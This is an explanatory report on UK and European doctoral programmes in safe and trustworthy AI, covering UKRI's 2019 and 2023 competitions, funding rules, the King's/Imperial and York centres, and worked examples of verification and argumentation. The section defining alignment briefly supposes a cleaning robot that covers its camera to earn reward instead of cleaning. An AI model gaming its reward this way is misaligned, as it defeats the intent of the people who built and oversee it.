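# Government-funded doctoral training centres in safe and trustworthy AI

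## What is a government-funded doctoral training centre?

A government-funded doctoral training centre is a PhD programme in a specified subject that a public research funder supports with a single large grant, usually for several yearly intakes of students. In Britain, such a programme is called a centre for doctoral training (CDT). A university or group of universities competes for the grant, recruits the students, and trains each year's intake, or cohort, partly as a group. In an ordinary PhD, by contrast, a student joins individually to work with one supervisor on one project.

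Since 2019 the British government has announced 28 of these centres in artificial intelligence (AI). Two count as the main centres devoted to safety because they have "Safe" in their titles: the centre in Safe and Trusted AI, which King's College London leads with Imperial College London, and the University of York's centre in Safe AI Systems (SAINTS).

A centre is one of several ways to pay for a PhD on AI safety. The others differ mostly in who picks the student, who picks the topic and who holds the money. These differences matter more than usual in this field because people disagree about what counts as safety research, and whoever controls the money has a large say in deciding.

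### Who pays for a PhD

A studentship provides a PhD student with a stipend to live on, tuition fees, and money for research costs such as equipment and travel. In Britain, the public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), largely sets the rates. According to UKRI's *Guidance for training grant holders*, the minimum stipend for 2026–27 is £21,805 and the fee level is £5,238. At those rates, a four-year studentship costs about £108,000 before research costs.

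UKRI funds students indirectly, through training grants to universities, which award the studentships. Its research councils pay for around 20% of postgraduate researchers in the country, or approximately 24,000 students in 2023–24, according to *Understanding the effect of UKRI stipend levels on UKRI studentships* (2025) by SQW, a consultancy that UKRI hired to look at stipends. Ten institutions had 46% of these students. UKRI's engineering and physical sciences council (EPSRC), which covers the fields nearest to AI, supports a larger share of the doctoral students in its subjects, about a third.

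The other four-fifths rely on money from universities, charities, companies or foreign governments, or on their own savings. SQW found that many other funders and universities base their stipends on UKRI's minimum, so UKRI still influences what many of these students live on.

### Four ways to fund a student

The simplest arrangement is the single studentship, in which a university has money for one student and the department advertises it with a project that a supervisor already has in mind. The university then chooses a student to fit the project. A recent example is the University of York's *Model-based assurance of AI for safety-critical applications*, with a closing date of 30 June 2026. Applicants had to quote the project's title, and the university would interview those it shortlisted. York advertised this studentship separately from its call for students at the centre, although the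 subject would suit the centre well. Safety research of this kind can take place in any department, outside any named programme, which makes it hard to count.

Some single studentships instead let the student bring the idea. UKRI's broad grants to universities, now called doctoral landscape awards, allow this. Under UKRI's *Doctoral training investment framework*, a university with such an award may define individual topics within a wide disciplinary area. In the arts and humanities, students can propose a topic themselves, according to Times Higher Education's *AHRC names winners of new PhD funding awards*.

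A centre for doctoral training groups individual doctoral projects under a shared subject. The funder opens a competition on a theme, here AI, and each team of academics bids with a narrower subject. The winning team then recruits students to work on that subject. UKRI now classes these centres as doctoral focal awards, which it reserves for areas that need many studentships in one place and a specially designed training programme. The university holds the money but must meet conditions, such as paying students at least the minimum stipend and limiting international students to a certain percentage of each cohort.

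A centre may admit students before their research topics are chosen. In its answers to applicants in *SAINTS CDT*, the University of York explains that it defines research projects after making offers. It also asks applicants not to contact the centre's co-investigators, because they take part in the selection. York therefore selects students for safe AI in general rather than for a particular project. Other centres may do this differently, but York's approach suits a programme that spends much of its first six months on taught courses and teamwork.

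Companies and other outside partners have some influence too. In the *PhD programme* of the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, at King's and Imperial, partners sponsor specific projects, supply practical problems for students and offer placements. Funders call such support, whether in cash or in kind, leverage. A sponsor presumably cares about the topic it pays for, though academics still supervise the work.

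The edge of a centre is also blurrier than the word suggests. In the recruitment notice UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI's *Apply Now*, the centre invited applications for at least four "aligned" studentships at King's. Aligned students join in the centre's activities but get their funding from elsewhere. A count of the people in a centre can therefore come out higher than a count of the people its grant pays for. (The word has nothing to do with the alignment of AI systems, which comes up below.)

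The nearest equivalent in continental Europe is the doctoral network, which the European Union funds through its Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, a scheme for training researchers and moving them between countries. Universities, research institutes and companies in several countries form a consortium and propose a joint programme. The European Commission's *MSCA Doctoral Networks 2025* calls for a supervisory board to co-ordinate training and research across the members, and for a career development plan that each candidate writes with a supervisor. The consortium normally outlines the projects in its proposal, so candidates apply for posts whose topics are already roughly defined.

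Each member of the network then recruits and employs its own candidates. In principle, they get an employment contract with a salary and social security, whereas a British student gets a stipend. The European Commission's *Information note for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Fellows in Doctoral Networks* (2024) describes two parts of the funding. The candidate receives one part as a living allowance, adjusted for the cost of living in the country, plus a mobility allowance and, if applicable, a family allowance. The employer manages the other part, which covers research, training and overheads, and must take any tuition fees from it.

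Under a rule with no British counterpart, a candidate must not have lived or mainly worked in the employer's country for more than 12 of the 36 months before starting. Somebody who has just finished a three-year degree in Paris ordinarily cannot take a network's post in France. Candidates may also spend up to a third of their time on secondment at other organisations in the network. A network's cohort is similar to a British centre's but is spread over several countries rather than kept in one or two places, so the network has to arrange for its candidates to meet.

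National governments on the continent also pay for graduate schools, and these are more like British centres. Germany, for example, funds the Konrad Zuse Schools, one of which is in reliable AI. The German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) passes federal money to a consortium whose members run the school, so academics choose the students and topics. One difference is that the schools take master's students as well as doctoral students, as DAAD's *Konrad Zuse Schools for AI talent made in Germany* set out when the competition opened.

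In an earmarked fellowship, by contrast, a funder, usually a philanthropic one, chooses an individual student and pays for that student's PhD on condition that the research concerns a named subject. The student proposes the topic, the funder decides whether it qualifies, and a university has to admit the student separately. One example is the *Technical PhD Fellowships* from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology. They cover five years of tuition and fees, and students can take them to whichever programme admits them. The institute also refunds short-listed applicants' application fees for up to five PhD programmes. Fellows do not share a building or a timetable of courses, although the institute invites them to events.

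A government that funds a centre leaves most of the detailed decisions to academics at the winning university, while a philanthropist who funds a fellowship keeps the two most important decisions, which are who receives the money and what the subject covers.

### Safe, trustworthy, aligned

An AI system is safe, in the ordinary engineering sense, when there is good reason to expect that it will not cause unacceptable harm in its intended use. *Training the next generation of experts*, from the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, calls a system safe if someone can give "some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour". The University of York emphasises harm and the fact that both systems and their surroundings change over time.

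Trustworthy AI is a broader term that comes mostly from policy. It covers systems that are reliable, fair, transparent, accountable, secure and safe enough for people to rely on. The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI uses it more narrowly, for a system in which the average user can have "well-placed confidence". "Well-placed" matters because people also trust systems that do not deserve it.

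Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. A system can do exactly what its training rewarded and still do the wrong thing. For example, if a developer rewards a cleaning robot whenever its camera detects no dirt, the robot may learn to cover the camera instead of cleaning.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another catastrophe that would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. A disaster from which humanity recovers is not existential, however many people it kills. The Future of Life Institute bases its fellowships on this idea and supports research that could help reduce the existential risk from AI to extremely low levels.

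### From 2019 to 2026

The British centres came out of a skills policy. A review of the AI industry led by Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, had proposed 200 more doctoral studentships a year in AI and related subjects. Times Higher Education described the centres that followed as part of a bid to keep the country's advantage in AI.

The government announced the first 16 centres, at 14 universities, on 21 February 2019. Their subjects ranged from music to medical diagnosis. The King's and Imperial centre was the only one with "safe" in its title, and the closest other title was that of the University of Bath's centre in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI. King's College London planned for around 65 students in five cohorts, the first starting that September (*King's to share in £100 million investment in AI*, 2019).

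For this round, Times Higher Education reported 1,000 students over five years, while UKRI gives around 1,000 over eight years and dates the investment to 2018. Both durations can be right, because with five yearly intakes from 2019 and a four-year PhD, the last students start in 2023 and finish in 2027, eight years after the first arrived.

The continental programmes followed within a few years. The EU was inviting proposals for doctoral networks in 2021, according to the European Commission's *Guide for Applicants Doctoral Networks 2021*, and the Future of Life Institute's fellowships date from the same year. In Germany, DAAD's *Konrad Zuse Schools* (2022) announced on 18 May 2022 that three consortia had won a combined €24 million in federal funding. The school in reliable AI, which belongs to Munich's two large universities, was due to take its first master's and PhD students that October,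 according to LMU's *Kick-off relAI* (2022).

Britain named 12 more centres on 31 October 2023, the day before governments and AI companies met at Bletchley Park for the AI Safety Summit. The official announcements mentioned the centres and the summit together. The summit probably explains the date of the announcement better than it explains the choice of subjects, because full proposals were due on 13 July, after UKRI had sifted the outline bids, and the government had announced the money earlier.

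Very few of the 12 centres had safety as their declared research subject. York's, then called Lifelong Safety Assurance of AI-enabled Autonomous Systems, was the only one with safety in its name. The University of Edinburgh had a centre in responsible and trustworthy language processing, and Heriot-Watt University had one in dependable robotics. Others covered subjects such as digital healthcare, farming and food, or the media. However, ministers promised in the UK government's *Britain to be made AI match-fit with £118 million skills package* that every student at all 12 would get training in responsible, trustworthy and safe AI.

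The first students of this second round were due to start in the 2024–25 academic year. In January 2024, UKRI launched a framework that replaced nine doctoral funding schemes with two kinds of grant, the landscape award and the focal award, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI announces £564 million for revamped PhD studentships*. Existing centres kept their names, but UKRI now gives new funding of this kind as focal awards. More recently, it announced over £40 million for more than 320 studentships in AI, data science and the biosciences, with three yearly intakes from 2026. Part of that money is for focal awards, so a new programme like the York centre may not be called a "centre for doctoral training".

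## How does the British government choose, pay for and renew its AI centres?

UKRI has run two competitions for AI centres, with winners announced in 2019 and 2023. The second is easier to follow because UKRI published the rules, its answers to bidders' questions and a summary of every bid that reached the final stage.

### From outline bid to award

For the 2023 round, UKRI offered up to £117 million for 10 to 15 centres. Each had to work in at least one of seven priority areas: science and research, health, environment and energy, sustainable agriculture and food, defence and security, the creative industries, and responsible and trustworthy AI.

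Safety research fit best under the area called responsible and trustworthy AI. UKRI described this area as research into AI that is secure, safe and reliable, that people can understand and trust, and whose failures they can investigate. Students would also learn about fairness, bias and ethics. The area covered qualities that AI ought to have wherever people use it, while most of the others covered particular settings, such as farms or hospitals.

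In its answers from a webinar on 13 January 2023, UKRI (2023) told a bidder that it called this area "research-focused" to separate research on responsible AI from the training in responsible innovation that all students would receive. A centre for AI in farming, for example, therefore has to teach its students to use AI responsibly but need not research how to make AI safe.

UKRI told teams studying the mathematics and computing that underlie AI to enter a separate EPSRC competition if they could not tie their work to any of the seven areas. A team proposing a mostly theoretical programme on AI safety could have argued for a place in either competition, and UKRI kept the right to move bids between them.

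The competition then had two rounds of judging. A university could lead at most two outline bids but could be a partner in any number. Outline bids were due on 23 February 2023, and a panel of academics, training managers and people who use research met on 25 and 26 April. The panel gave equal weight to the bid's fit with the call, the team's plans for managing the centre and looking after students, and the training itself. To fit the call, a team had to show a national need for people with the skills it proposed to teach.

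Thirty-two teams reached the full proposal stage. UKRI (2023) published their summaries so that companies and other organisations could offer to join before the proposals were due in July. The teams could add partners at this point but not substantially change what their centre was about.

A full proposal had ten pages for the main case, two for an equality and diversity strategy, and one for the centre's plan to train students in responsible AI. An expert panel read the proposals in the week of 4 September and gave the teams comments to answer. UKRI did not seek written reviews from specialist referees, which is a common step for research grants. Interview panels met on 20 and 21 September, and each ranked its proposals and sorted them into bands of similar quality. UKRI compared the lists to make rankings roughly equivalent across panels.

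UKRI considered both how the bids ranked and how the awards would spread across the seven priority areas, so a good bid could lose to a slightly weaker one in an area with fewer winners. When a bidder asked whether UKRI would divide the awards proportionately among the areas, it said only that it would consider the balance of the portfolio. It said elsewhere that balance might include where in the country the investment would have an effect.

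Twelve of the 32 bids won. The winners were not spread very evenly across subjects. By my count below, four deal mainly with responsible or trustworthy AI, and none has defence or security in its title. None of the 32 titles mentions defence either, so this gap probably reflects who bid well in the spring more than any decision in the autumn.

### What the criteria reward

UKRI scored the full proposals on five criteria, all with the same weight:

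- the quality of the students' training, including taught courses, work as a cohort and preparation for different careers
- the research environment, including the number and record of supervisors, the facilities and the outside partners
- added value, meaning what the centre would do for the country's supply of skilled people in a priority area
- an inclusive research culture, which covers diversity, mentoring, wellbeing and the careers of staff
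- resources and management, which covers leadership, independent advice, value for money and plans to raise more of it

Most of these criteria concern the quality of the training programme. The importance of the research subject counted only under added value, as a need for skills. A plan for mentoring and diversity carried the same weight as the whole research environment.

UKRI expected each centre to have around 20 to 40 supervisors, most with international reputations and a record of seeing PhD students through. This makes sense when the money is for doctoral training, because three supervisors cannot look after 50 students for eight years, even if their idea is brilliant. But the requirement favours subjects that already have many senior academics. A new field with only a handful of professors in the country would find it hard to bid, however important its subject.

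Bidders did not have to say which risks from AI matter most, compare the harm they hoped to prevent with other harms, or show that their students' research would make any particular disaster less likely. UKRI could therefore fund teams concerned with quite different dangers without deciding which was worse. In the summaries that UKRI published, York's team wrote about a cancer-screening service that might change after deployment and start to endanger patients, while Edinburgh's wrote about biased language data and applications that take decisions away from people.

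A team could have entered on the same terms whether it feared human extinction from AI or thought such fears absurd. Either way, the panels would have scored it on its supervisors, courses, culture and management.

Letting academics choose which AI risks to study is defensible because a centre can then change its priorities. UKRI was choosing programmes in 2023 whose last students will finish in 2032, and if it had fixed its own list of risks at the start, it would probably have got some of them wrong. UKRI also gave credit for this flexibility, since the management criterion included arrangements for adapting the centre as research changes.

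The defence is weaker because UKRI did favour some subjects. It decided that farming and the creative industries each deserved a priority area, so it could also have asked teams in responsible AI to explain why their chosen risks deserved public money. Instead, the mix of safety research depended heavily on which universities had large groups and good plans for training.

On its page about responsible AI, UKRI listed fairness, inclusivity, privacy, reliability, transparency and accountability as examples of what students might learn to consider. Teams could add other subjects, but nothing encouraged them to cover severe or unlikely harms.

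### Who pays for what

The 12 centres share £117 million, an average of £9.75 million each. Each award lasts 102 months, which allows six months to set up and then five yearly intakes of students on four-year PhDs. A centre that began in April 2024 could take its first students that autumn and its last in 2028, and that last group would have until 2032 to finish.

UKRI expected each centre to train at least 50 students, normally with at least ten in each intake. That would make 600 across the 12 centres, but several teams planned for more. York's outline bid was for 60 students, Surrey's for more than 80, and Imperial's centre in digital healthcare for 100 plus at least five clinical fellows.

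In 2019 the totals were £100 million, 16 centres and around 1,000 students, an average of £6.25 million and about 60 students per centre. The second round gave more money to fewer centres. Some of the increase covers higher stipends and fees, because UKRI adds an allowance for inflation to each award.

UKRI says that it pays 100% of the full economic cost of a centre, but the rules leave out several of the larger costs. UKRI pays for stipends, fees, students' research expenses and the staff who run the centre. The university has to pay for buildings, central administration, the time that academics spend supervising their students, and any piece of equipment that costs more than £10,000.

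The equipment rule is especially awkward for AI. One bidder pointed out that AI research needs more and more computing power and asked how universities were supposed to pay for it. UKRI told bidders to use existing facilities where they could, and said that computing time from a university or partner would count as in-kind support. The rule probably matters more to researchers who train or test large models than to those who study safety arguments, law or logical methods, who may need little more than a good laptop.

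Outside money also helps to pay for the students. UKRI must cover at least half the studentship costs of each student it supports, and the rest can come from the university, companies or other partners. A centre can use money from these partners to pay for some students in full or cover part of the cost of many.

The SUSTAIN centre, which applies AI to farming and food, is one example. The University of Lincoln leads it with universities in Aberdeen, Strathclyde and Belfast. In its outline bid, the team planned to train 60 PhD students, with UKRI paying for 40 and industry and the universities paying for the other 20. If the team instead spread all the money evenly, UKRI would cover two-thirds of each student's costs, comfortably above the minimum. Either way, UKRI's money alone would not fund 50 students.

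UKRI set no minimum for this outside support, or leverage, but made clear that both it and the Treasury expected some. As a guide, it told bidders that earlier centres had typically attracted support worth 20% to 40% of UKRI's investment. When it announced the winners, UKRI put the total outside support at £110 million, or 94% of its own spending.

That is a very large jump, but it calls for caution because the £110 million includes contributions in kind, such as expertise and the use of facilities. UKRI required partners to estimate the value of this help and confirm it in a letter, but it gave no split between cash and kind for the winners. One losing bid, from Queen Mary University of London for a centre in AI and music, had £1.3 million in cash and £2.6 million in kind from industry. If the winners had similar proportions, much of the £110 million could not be spent on stipends.

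The partners are often companies that build the technology a centre studies. Edinburgh's language-processing team listed DeepMind, Meta, Google, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft among its partners, and planned for partners to set problems and host interns. This lets students see real systems that they could hardly see otherwise. But some students will study the risks of products made by organisations that help to train them. This is one reason for centres to have independent advice, which UKRI requires.

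At the time of the 2023 competition, international students could make up at most 30% of each cohort on a training grant. That figure comes from a bidder's question, which UKRI answered without correcting the figure. International students who fund themselves can still join a centre's activities as aligned students, but they do not count towards its minimum size or its leverage.

### The centres that work on safety, trust or responsibility

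Six of the 28 centres have safety, trust or responsibility at their core, though the boundary is a matter of judgement. The team behind Heriot-Watt's centre, D2AIR, named responsible and trustworthy AI as its main priority area. Northumbria's centre has none of these words in its title, but it seems to belong in the group because its students learn to design and govern AI around the needs and rights of citizens. SUSTAIN does not belong because its main purpose is better farming, although the centre aims for AI that farmers can understand and trust.

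The descriptions of the 2023 centres below are based on their outline bids. The number for the King's and Imperial centre comes from King's College London's studentship notice *Participatory auditing of AI assistants for article generation*.

| Centre | Announced | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| King's College London and Imperial College London: Safe and Trusted AI | 2019 | AI whose behaviour people can check and justifiably trust, mainly through explicit models; more than 60 students in five cohorts |
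| University of Bath: Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI (ART-AI) | 2019 | AI that is open to scrutiny and whose makers and users can answer for it |
| University of York: Lifelong Safety Assurance of AI-enabled Autonomous Systems (SAINTS) | 2023 | Keeping autonomous systems safe after deployment, as they and their surroundings change; 60 students planned |
| University of Edinburgh: Responsible and Trustworthy in-the-world Natural Language Processing | 2023 | Language technology that works responsibly in ordinary life, including its design, law and ethics; at least 50 students planned |
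| Heriot-Watt University and University of Edinburgh: Dependable and Deployable AI for Robotics (D2AIR) | 2023 | Robots that are safe and dependable enough to use in homes, factories and harsh environments |
| Northumbria University: Citizen-Centred AI | 2023 | AI that citizens help to design, with attention to inequality, mistrust and harm |

These centres' research programmes have little in common. A student at York might study when a driverless car is safe enough to put on the road, while one at Northumbria might study how a welfare system treats the people who depend on it. Counting all their places as British "AI safety PhDs" therefore means defining safety very broadly.

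### What happened when King's and Imperial bid again

Once a centre's grant has no money left for new intakes, its team must apply for more in the next competition, if there is one. UKRI calls this a bid to "refresh" a centre. In 2023 it assessed these bids by the same process and criteria as bids for new centres, and did not set aside any places for them.

A bidder objected that existing centres had a clear advantage because they already had partners. UKRI replied that it would treat all bids equally, and that existing centres should use their achievements to support their case and show what further investment would add. It did not give reviewers its own information about how existing centres had performed, so the panels had to rely on what each team chose to write about its record. That seems an odd way to decide whether to keep funding a centre, but the approach protected newcomers and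 kept a centre's past problems from counting against it unless its team mentioned them.

Elizabeth Black of King's led the bid to continue the Safe and Trusted AI centre. The new centre was to be called Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI, or STaR-AI. Six of the nine team members were from King's and three from Imperial.

The planned centre was broader than the first. It would still cover AI that reasons with explicit rules and models, but students would also learn to combine this with systems that learn from data. They would study social science, law and philosophy, and people without a computer science background could apply. Adding "responsible" to the title brought it closer to the name of UKRI's priority area.

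STaR-AI was one of the 32 bids UKRI invited to the final stage, but it was not among the 12 centres UKRI announced in October 2023, so the King's and Imperial centre lost its public funding for new students.

UKRI did not explain why. Under its rules, it publishes only the reference number and rank of an unsuccessful proposal and keeps the assessment confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the panel thought the bid was weaker than its rivals or whether UKRI thought it already had enough centres of this kind.

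Competition in this area was strong. Besides the four winners in the table and STaR-AI, the 32 bids included one from the University of Glasgow to train 53 students in human-centred, responsible AI, and one from the University of Nottingham to train 60 in trustworthy, responsible AI. Neither won. By this count, four of the seven bids in this area succeeded, compared with eight of the 25 in all other areas. These figures don't suggest that UKRI neglected responsible AI. A fifth award in the same area may instead have been hard to justify, although with so few bids this is only a guess.

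Other incumbents besides King's also missed out. The University of Leeds had run a centre in AI for medical diagnosis since 2019, and Swansea University wanted to build on its current centre in AI and advanced computing. Both reached the last 32 but did not win. The list of 32 includes no bid led by Bath, home of the other 2019 centre in the table. Imperial's bid in digital healthcare, which also promised to build on established work, did win.

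When a centre loses a competition, little changes for students who have already started, because the original grant supports them until they finish. The loss affects prospective students and the university, which has spent years assembling supervisors, courses and partners for a programme that can no longer use UKRI's money to recruit.

King's College London now runs the King's Prize Doctoral Programme in Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI, which has the same name and abbreviation as the unsuccessful bid. The university says the programme builds on the success of the earlier centre. Its supervisors come from informatics, digital humanities and law, and their projects range from new ways to certify that an AI system is safe to the effects of AI on work. Students still train partly as a cohort.

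The programme differs in some ways from the plan that UKRI saw. King's presents it as its own and does not list Imperial as a partner, name an outside funder or say how many students it will take. The name "King's Prize" suggests that the university is paying. If so, King's can set the programme's size and rules, but it can also close the programme without breaking an eight-year commitment to anyone. The subject has survived at King's, but its position is probably less secure.

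### What UKRI and the government have funded since

UKRI has announced a good deal of money for doctoral students since the 2023 round, but hardly any of it is specifically for safe or trustworthy AI.

The largest announcement that mentions AI is a package of over £40 million for more than 320 studentships, with intakes from 2026. King's College London, which won a share, reported it on 16 December 2025 in *King's awarded BBSRC funding for three new doctoral training programmes*. BBSRC is the public research council for biology, which suggests that the money is mainly for biology.

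Over £24 million of the package goes to ten industrial awards, in which companies such as AstraZeneca, Nestlé and Unilever help universities design and deliver training for over 170 students. The remainder, over £17 million, goes to eight doctoral focal awards for more than 150 students. UKRI lists three of the eight under AI and data for the biosciences and five under engineering biology. In these eight, AI is a tool, for example for designing enzymes or interpreting data about tissues. None of the 18 awards focuses on AI safety.

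Focal awards could still support such a subject, since they are now the grants that fund new centres like York's. As of August 2026, however, UKRI's *Doctoral focal award investments* listed no current award with a title about safe, trusted or responsible AI, though the 12 AI centres are on a separate page. The nearest subjects were cyber-physical risk at University College London (UCL), cyber security at Bristol and machine learning systems at Edinburgh.

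The government also offers 500 domestic doctoral students in fields such as cyber security, machine learning and quantum technology up to £10,000 a year on top of their stipends through a scheme called TechExpert, according to its page *TechExpert*. The page's change record, *TechExpert* (2026), indicates that the government renamed the scheme "TechFirst PhD Support" in July 2026.

The scheme has a budget of £48.4 million, according to the University of Edinburgh's *TechExpert* (2025). Top-ups of £10,000 a year for 500 people would cost about £20 million over four years, so the budget must also cover other things, presumably including the extra support the government promises. Edinburgh describes the scheme as a pilot to test whether a higher stipend makes a PhD competitive with a first job in industry. A good AI graduate can earn far more than a student's stipend by joining a company.

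TechExpert works only through existing programmes. According to the University of Oxford's *Government's national skills drive increases tech-focused doctoral stipends*, the money goes to new students in selected centres for doctoral training and focal awards. These students could receive £31,000 a year, tax-free, and have to take part in some additional activities in return. The centres Oxford mentions cover autonomous machines, AI for the environment, robotics for net zero and engineering biology. AI for the environment is one of the 12 AI centres from 2023, so the scheme is at least open to centres of the same type as York's.

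Only students who qualify for home fees, typically British and Irish students, can get the extra money. Two people doing the same training in the same cohort could therefore receive £31,000 and about £21,000. Asked in a parliamentary question in September 2025 how this restriction might affect Britain's competitiveness in AI, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the scholarships focus on domestic talent and that the government was committed to the country's position as a leader in AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). TechExpert might help a centre recruit safety researchers, but it gives students no reason to choose safety over any other eligible subject.

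A newer source of studentships is a laboratory for basic research on AI, which UKRI invited universities to bid for in 2026. UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab* set out a research grant of up to £7.5 million for the first 18 months, with up to £32 million more if the work passed a review, and a separate six-year training grant. UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment Form* (2026) gave the planned split as about £38 million for research and £2 million for training. The laboratory would also get up to two million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing in modern AI. Its doctoral students should therefore have much less trouble with computing than the bidder who raised the problem in 2023.

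UKRI ended up launching two laboratories. It says each has £2 million for at least ten doctoral students. UCL leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab, which will look for alternatives to the methods behind many current AI systems. The University of Oxford, working with UCL and Imperial, leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD) Lab, which will study systems that learn more effectively and adapt when circumstances change. Both descriptions come from SES's *£60m investment backs next generation of UK AI research*.

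Neither laboratory has safety as its declared subject. Some of their work could still be useful for safety, because a new method may be easier to understand or control than the present ones. But the same research could also produce more capable systems that are no safer. The two laboratories will train a minimum of 20 students between them, a third as many as York plans to train.

A team that wants a public grant to train a large group of PhD students in AI safety probably has its best chance in another competition like those of 2019 and 2023. The present AI centres take their last students in 2028, so UKRI would have to choose the winners of a new round by about then to avoid a gap. York would have to bid again, and under the 2023 rules its existing centre would not guarantee it a place.

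## What does the King's and Imperial centre mean by safe and trusted AI?

The centre calls an AI system safe when there is some assurance that it behaves correctly, and trusted when users can have well-placed confidence in it. The centre added "well-placed" later. Its original definition required only that the average user have confidence in the system and its decisions.

King's College London's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI*, an early flyer for applicants, described the worries behind these definitions. Developers of driverless cars and image recognition often could not give assurance about how their systems would behave. Even where AI worked well, users often got no explanation of its decisions, engineers sometimes did not understand those decisions either, and biased data could distort the results.

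A system can be safe without being trusted. Engineers might prove that a robot will never hit anyone, but the people working beside it might still distrust it because it keeps stopping for no obvious reason.

Elizabeth Black, the centre's director, says in King's College London's *Reimagining AI Futures* that safe AI comes with formal, technical guarantees, not just "some assurance", that it will behave as intended and stay within its safety constraints. For trust, she wants systems that can explain their decisions to people from all walks of life. She also wants people to know when an AI system is making a decision about them and to be confident that it will not make existing inequalities worse. Nobody can prove this last point mathematically, which helps to explain why the centre, known for logic, also trains its students in ethics and law.

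### Why the centre chose symbolic AI

A system's behaviour can be correct only relative to a statement of what the system should do. A formal guarantee requires writing that statement precisely and comparing it with a precise description of the system. Symbolic AI makes this much easier because it represents knowledge and reasoning in explicit rules, logic or models that people can inspect.

A bank might refuse a mortgage whenever the repayments would exceed 40% of the applicant's income. Anyone can read that rule, an applicant can learn why the bank refused, and a programmer can check whether the software ever breaks the rule. If the bank instead trains a neural network on past decisions, the network stores what it has learned across thousands or millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a reason.

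The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI claims that explicit models are easier for people to verify, get explanations from and work with. Its two universities were also already strong in the relevant fields, including logic and verification, automated planning (working out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal) and computational argumentation. The focus on explicit models therefore suited the available supervisors as well as the centre's definitions of safe and trusted AI.

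### Checking a warehouse robot

Verification means proving or exhaustively checking that a model of a system satisfies a stated property. A small invented example shows how it works.

A robot fetches boxes from a warehouse aisle that workers also use. It first checks whether the aisle is empty. If so, it gives itself clearance, then drives in when it is ready. An engineer can model this with five states, assuming that either the robot or a worker acts at each step, but not both.

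| State | What can happen next under the first rule | What can happen next under the repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot waiting, aisle empty | A worker enters (go to 2), or the robot checks the aisle and gets clearance (go to 3) | The same |
| 2. Robot waiting, aisle occupied | The worker leaves (go to 1) | The same |
| 3. Robot cleared, aisle empty | A worker enters (go to 4), or the robot drives in (go to 5) | The same |
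| 4. Robot cleared, aisle occupied | The worker leaves (go to 3), or the robot drives in (go to 5) | The worker leaves (go to 3), or the robot cancels its clearance (go to 2) |
| 5. Robot inside the aisle | The robot finishes and leaves (go to 1) | The same |

The property is that the robot never enters an occupied aisle. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, the engineer can write it like this:

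G (occupied → X ¬inside)

G means "at every step", the arrow means "if this, then that", X means "at the next step", and ¬ means "not". The whole line means that whenever a worker is in the aisle, the robot is not inside at the next step.

The engineer, or more likely a program, now lists every state the system can reach. The system starts in state 1, from which it can get to states 2 and 3, and from state 3 it can get to states 4 and 5. All five states are therefore reachable, and the aisle is occupied in states 2 and 4. State 2 is fine because it leads only to state 1, but state 4 is a problem because the robot can drive straight into the occupied aisle.

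The path 1, 3, 4, 5 therefore breaks the property. The robot checks the aisle and gets clearance, a worker walks in, and the robot then enters on outdated clearance.

The engineer repairs the rule by making the robot check again just before it moves and cancel its clearance if somebody is there. All five states are still reachable, since a worker can walk in after the first check. But state 4 now leads only to states 2 and 3, so the robot can enter the aisle only from state 3, when the aisle is empty. The property therefore holds on every path, however long.

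Ordinary testing could easily miss the original fault, because the robot might make a thousand trips before a worker walked in after the check but before the move. The exhaustive search finds that path however unlikely it is.

Verification is difficult because the number of states grows very quickly. Ten robots with five states each have nearly ten million combinations, not counting the workers. Many verification researchers work on ways to avoid checking every combination individually.

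### What the proof leaves open

The proof applies only to the model, and the model may be wrong. Here, the robot's second check and its move into the aisle happen in a single step. If a real robot takes a second to start moving, a worker can walk in before it does, and the original fault returns. The engineer has also assumed that nobody enters while the robot is inside.

The property may also be poorly chosen. "Never enters an occupied aisle" allows a robot to keep driving when a worker walks in after it. A robot that never leaves its parking space also satisfies the property, so the engineer should add a second one, that the robot eventually fetches its box. The repaired rule fails the second property if workers use the aisle so often that the robot waits forever.

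The largest gap in the model is its treatment of "occupied", because it assumes the robot always detects correctly whether someone is in the aisle. A real robot would probably rely on a camera and a neural network trained to recognise people, and that network is much harder to check than a model with five states.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), co-written by researchers at Imperial, shows how hard it is to prove that an image classifier gives the same answer when somebody rotates, shifts, stretches or resizes the picture. Even a small range of rotations contains infinitely many pictures, so the method encloses all the possible pictures in a simpler mathematical shape and calculates a lower limit on how far the original label's score stays above each other label's score. If that limit is above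 zero for every other label, the proof succeeds and the answer never changes within the range. If it is below zero for any label, the question stays undecided, because the classifier may be fine and the enclosing shape too loose.

With a tighter shape, they settled up to 32% more cases than earlier methods. This is good progress, but the tests used MNIST and CIFAR10, standard collections of handwritten digits and small photographs, and a warehouse camera produces far larger and messier images.

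A proof of this kind guarantees that tilting a picture does not change the network's answer, but the answer may still be wrong. A network that mistakes a crouching worker for a box might make the same mistake at every angle.

### Arguments that a user can challenge

Verification mostly contributes to safety as the centre defines it, while computational argumentation does more for trust. Argumentation represents a decision as a set of arguments, some of which attack or support others, and uses a fixed procedure to work out which ones to accept.

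Suppose a bank's system considers three arguments about a mortgage:

- A: the bank should approve the application.
- B: the applicant missed a payment last year, which attacks A.
- C: the missed payment was the bank's own mistake, which attacks B.

In the simplest version, an argument stands if every argument that attacks it falls. Nothing attacks C, so C stands. B therefore falls, and A stands again. Without C, the system would refuse the mortgage.

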